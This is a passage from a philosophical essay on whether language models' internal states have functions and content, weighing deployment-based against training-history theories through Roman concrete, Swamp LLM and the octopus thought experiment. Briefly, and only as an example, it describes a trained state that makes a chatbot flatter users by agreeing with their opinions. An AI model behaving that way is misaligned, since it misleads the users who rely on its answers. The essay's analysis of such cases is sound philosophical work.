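This is harder to extend to the parts of a network. A watch spring gets its function from the intention of the watchmaker, who puts it in to drive the hands. But nobody puts in the states of a neural network, which emerge during training. As Williams reports, Hurshman argued in a 2024 article in the journal *Synthese* that the components of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers can't intend a part to do something without beliefs about how it works, and they lack those beliefs.

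Williams replies that a component can have a function even if its makers had intentions only about the whole system. On his account, a component has the function of doing *F* if doing *F* contributes to the system's deployment function. His example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive the sea, so Williams concludes that forming these structures was a function of the minerals. Similarly, if a state helps a chatbot answer questions correctly by carrying information about size and distance, then carrying that information is its function, even if the engineers don't know about it.

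Hurshman's argument may also apply to fewer components as research advances. Once engineers have found a state, tested what it does and decided to keep it for that reason, they have the beliefs that Hurshman says they lack.

Williams sets three requirements for a theory of function in AI, two of which are that a component must be able to malfunction and a state must be able to misrepresent. He thinks deployment functions meet these two because people expect the whole system to do something, and a part can fail to contribute to that. He considers Cummins's systemic theory too weak because it includes no standard that the whole system ought to meet.

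The definition may not allow for every kind of malfunction. Suppose one batch of Roman concrete contained the wrong ash, so the plates never formed. Its minerals never contributed to durability by forming plates, so under the definition they never had that function. To call them defective, we have to compare them with the minerals in good batches. On the selected-effects theory, a damaged pineal gland is defective because it fails to do what earlier glands were selected for. Williams needs a similar way to decide which other components set the standard.

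The third requirement is that functions should help explain what researchers want to understand, and Williams thinks only deployment functions meet it. Researchers who study a model's internal states mostly want to predict failures, fix bad behaviour and make models more useful. They judge success by what people now use the model for, which may differ from what training rewarded.

Basing a state's function on what users want has a clear advantage when raters' approval doesn't match the facts. A sailor who asks whether a lighthouse is visible wants the truth, so a state that helps answer him has the function of tracking facts about the lighthouse, even if training rewarded only what pleased raters.

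But some failures are hard to explain without the training history. Suppose training has produced a state that tracks the user's opinions and makes the model agree with them. In a chatbot meant for factual questions, this state doesn't contribute to the chatbot's deployment function, so it has no deployment function of its own. On Williams's account it would seem to represent nothing, although researchers who wanted to stop the flattery would naturally say that it represents what the user believes.

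People may also have different purposes for the same model. The sailor wants to know about the lighthouse, while the company may want him to keep his subscription. *Functions and Representations in AI Systems*, a Danish research programme at the Pioneer Centre for AI whose members include Williams, lists the role of users' and designers' intentions among its open questions.

### Identical models with different histories

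Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine two duplicates of a fully trained model for which historical functions and deployment functions give different results. One duplicate has had only pre-training. The other has had no training, and they call it Swamp LLM, after a philosophical story in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to form an exact duplicate of a man.

On their view, Swamp LLM's states have no content at first, because nothing in the world caused them to be as they are and no past success determines which of its outputs count as correct. The pre-trained duplicate lacks only the content its twin got from fine-tuning.

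On Williams's account, as soon as people use either model to answer factual questions, its states have the same functions as those of the fully trained model. All three models work the same way internally, so the same states make the same contributions. This fits how an engineer would treat them. If one started giving wrong answers about lighthouses, the engineer would look for the faulty component without asking how the model got its parameters.

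However, a state can have the function of carrying information only if it can carry information. Even in Swamp LLM's first conversation, its states can vary with the real distance to a lighthouse if the sailor tells it that distance. Its stored facts are more of a problem, because its parameters fit the Great Wall's width only by luck, whereas the trained model answers correctly because people who knew the width wrote about it. If information requires a causal connection, Swamp LLM's parameters carry none about the wall. Williams could appeal to some other relation, such as a match in structure between the states and the world, but he would then have to explain why a lucky match is enough.

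The accounts also differ about a fully trained model when its use changes. Suppose people stop asking it questions and use it only to write fairy tales, including one in which a princess on the Moon admires the Great Wall. The state for size and distance keeps the function that training gave it, but it may lose the deployment function of tracking what is visible, because nobody wants the tales to be accurate.

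A state could have both kinds of function, just as a screwdriver made for driving screws can also be kept for opening paint tins. If training favoured a state for tracking approval, its function in deployment might still be to track facts. When that state leads the model to humour the sailor, it performs its training function but fails at its deployment function. Developers could usefully describe the problem this way.

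But to say what the state represents, we have to choose between its deployment functions and its historical functions. Deployment functions don't require anybody to interpret the state, so they may satisfy Coelho Mollo and Millière's definition of intrinsic meaning as worded. They still make content depend on what people currently want from the model. Historical functions don't, so they are a better basis for the claim that a model's states have content of their own.

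### Does a function need an organism?

Nothing goes badly for a language model when it gives a wrong answer, so some philosophers think it can't have functions of its own, however it was trained. A pointer dog is different because it was an animal with needs before anybody bred it for hunting.

One theory of biological function implies this directly. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) bases functions on the current organisation of a system that maintains itself, such as a living body, in which the heart and the rest of the body keep each other alive. Under this theory, an animal formed by lightning would have functions at once, because its organs would already be keeping each other alive. Swamp LLM would have no functions, and neither would a trained model. Accurate answers may bring in customers who pay for the servers, but people keep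 the model running.

Cojocariu's objection that a model borrows its connection with the world from human raters rests on a similar idea. The standard cases of teleosemantics are frogs, bees and bacteria, which interact with the things they represent and may die if they misrepresent them. A language model encounters only text and succeeds by producing acceptable language. Cojocariu argues that teleosemantics presupposed the organisms' contact with the world and merely described it in terms of functions. The same description seems to fit a language model, but the model lacks that contact.

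Cojocariu illustrates this with settlers who take a language model to Mars. Going outside can kill them there, so words like "outside" and "breathe" soon take on new associations. The model keeps recommending a walk in the fresh air until somebody trains it on text from Mars. Cojocariu compares it to a map of Earth that has no connection with the ground the settlers stand on.

The example shows that the model is out of date, but not that its states have no content. A defender of teleosemantics can say that the states misrepresent conditions on Mars. Cojocariu also compares language models to a map that someone drew from other maps without ever visiting the terrain. Such a map is still about the terrain, and if it puts a harbour in the wrong place, it is wrong about the harbour. But the map has this content because people use it as a map, so the comparison leaves open whether the model's states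 have functions that don't depend on how people use them.

### Enactivist doubts about content

Cojocariu draws on Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who defend a radical form of enactivism, the view that minds consist in an organism's active dealings with its surroundings. They accept that selection can give an animal states with the function of guiding its responses to things around it, but they deny that these states represent those things in a way that could be true or false. In their view, such content arises only with social practices such as language.

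Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, separate two demands in this objection. The first is that a state with content must be capable of being true or false. The second is that it must represent its object in a particular way, as someone might think of the same man as Mark Twain or as Samuel Clemens without realising they are the same person. Mann and Pain argue that teleosemantics meets the first demand and doesn't have to meet the second, because Millikan has her own explanation of how people can fail to realise that two thoughts are about the same thing.

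Hutto and Myin assume that a teleosemantic theory can use only correlations and functions, and argue that adding a function to a correlation doesn't produce something that can be true or false. Mann and Pain reply that Millikan's theory starts from what the receiver of a signal needs to succeed, not from correlations. On that theory, a bee's dance can be false even if dances correlate well with food.

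Mann and Pain concede that theories like Neander's, and perhaps Dretske's, combine correlation with function and may be open to the objection. This matters for language models because Coelho Mollo and Millière also require a state to carry information and have the function of doing so. To use Mann and Pain's defence, they may have to rely more on Millikan and say which later layers use a state and what must be true for those layers to succeed.

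Mann and Pain also discuss artefacts, such as a car with automatic headlights. A signal in the car tracks the level of light outside and turns the lamps on when it gets dark. If the signal fails, the driver may be unable to see the road. Mann and Pain describe biological signals in the same terms, so their account of failure doesn't depend on the system being alive. But engineers designed the signal to match the light, so the example doesn't show that an artefact can have functions independently of its makers.

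Hutto and Myin's objection also applies to animals, since it would deny content to the frog's visual state as well as to the model's states. If it succeeds, teleosemantics is wrong about its own best examples, whether or not anyone applies it to language models.

### An octopus that earns its food

Cojocariu's contrast between animals and language models requires a difference that matters for function. One proposed difference is that in biology, the organism that has the representation is also the one whose survival provides the selection pressure. Honeybees don't quite fit, because the workers that dance and follow dances leave few or no offspring. Selection favours their behaviour mainly because it helps the colony's queen and males reproduce. The system that represents is therefore partly separate from the one that reproduces, although both are alive and belong to the same colony.

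Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns the patterns in the messages that two castaways send each other. It then cuts the cable and answers the castaways itself. The octopus has never seen a coconut, and Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that its messages about coconuts intuitively mean nothing. They argue against extending this conclusion to language models, however. The octopus is an organism with needs, so being an organism isn't enough to make its states about coconuts.

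Now suppose one castaway discovers the octopus and starts to feed it. She asks about the coconut trees on her island, checks each answer by looking at them, and gives the octopus a fish only when the answer is true. The octopus comes to depend on these fish. After long training, some state in its brain controls its answers because that state carries information about the trees. The octopus gets this information from the castaway's earlier messages.

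The remaining difference between this octopus and a language model is that the octopus gets hungry. Both work only with text, and a human judge sets the standard of success for both. If the octopus's state nevertheless represents something about coconut trees, then neither of those shared features prevents a language model's states from having content.

The best reply to the objection from organisms is that hunger explains why the fish works as a reward, but not what the state represents. Suppose the castaway replaces the fish with a device that strengthens the same connections in the octopus's brain whenever an answer is true, without satisfying any need. The same state would gain the same influence because it carried the same information about the trees. On the selected-effects theory, gaining influence for that reason gives the state its function. If this explanation doesn't depend on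 the octopus's need for food, a language model's lack of needs is no reason to deny that its states have functions.

Someone who thinks functions need an organism can answer that the device removes both the octopus's hunger and the harm that a wrong answer used to do it. A wrong answer is now only one that the device doesn't reinforce. On this view, the history explains why the state has its influence, but nothing makes its failures real failures. Coelho Mollo and Millière would reply that a standard of correctness is only descriptive, so a state can fall short of it without harming anybody.

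The requirement of an organism has some independent support, because it would explain why a clay crystal that fails to split isn't defective, which is hard to explain by selection alone. But it would also rule out the brewers' stick, which seems to have the function of carrying yeast although it has no interests and nobody intended it to carry any. A defender could say that the stick's function depends on the brewers' interest in good beer. A language model's functions might then depend similarly on people's interest in true answers, so they would not be fully the model's own.
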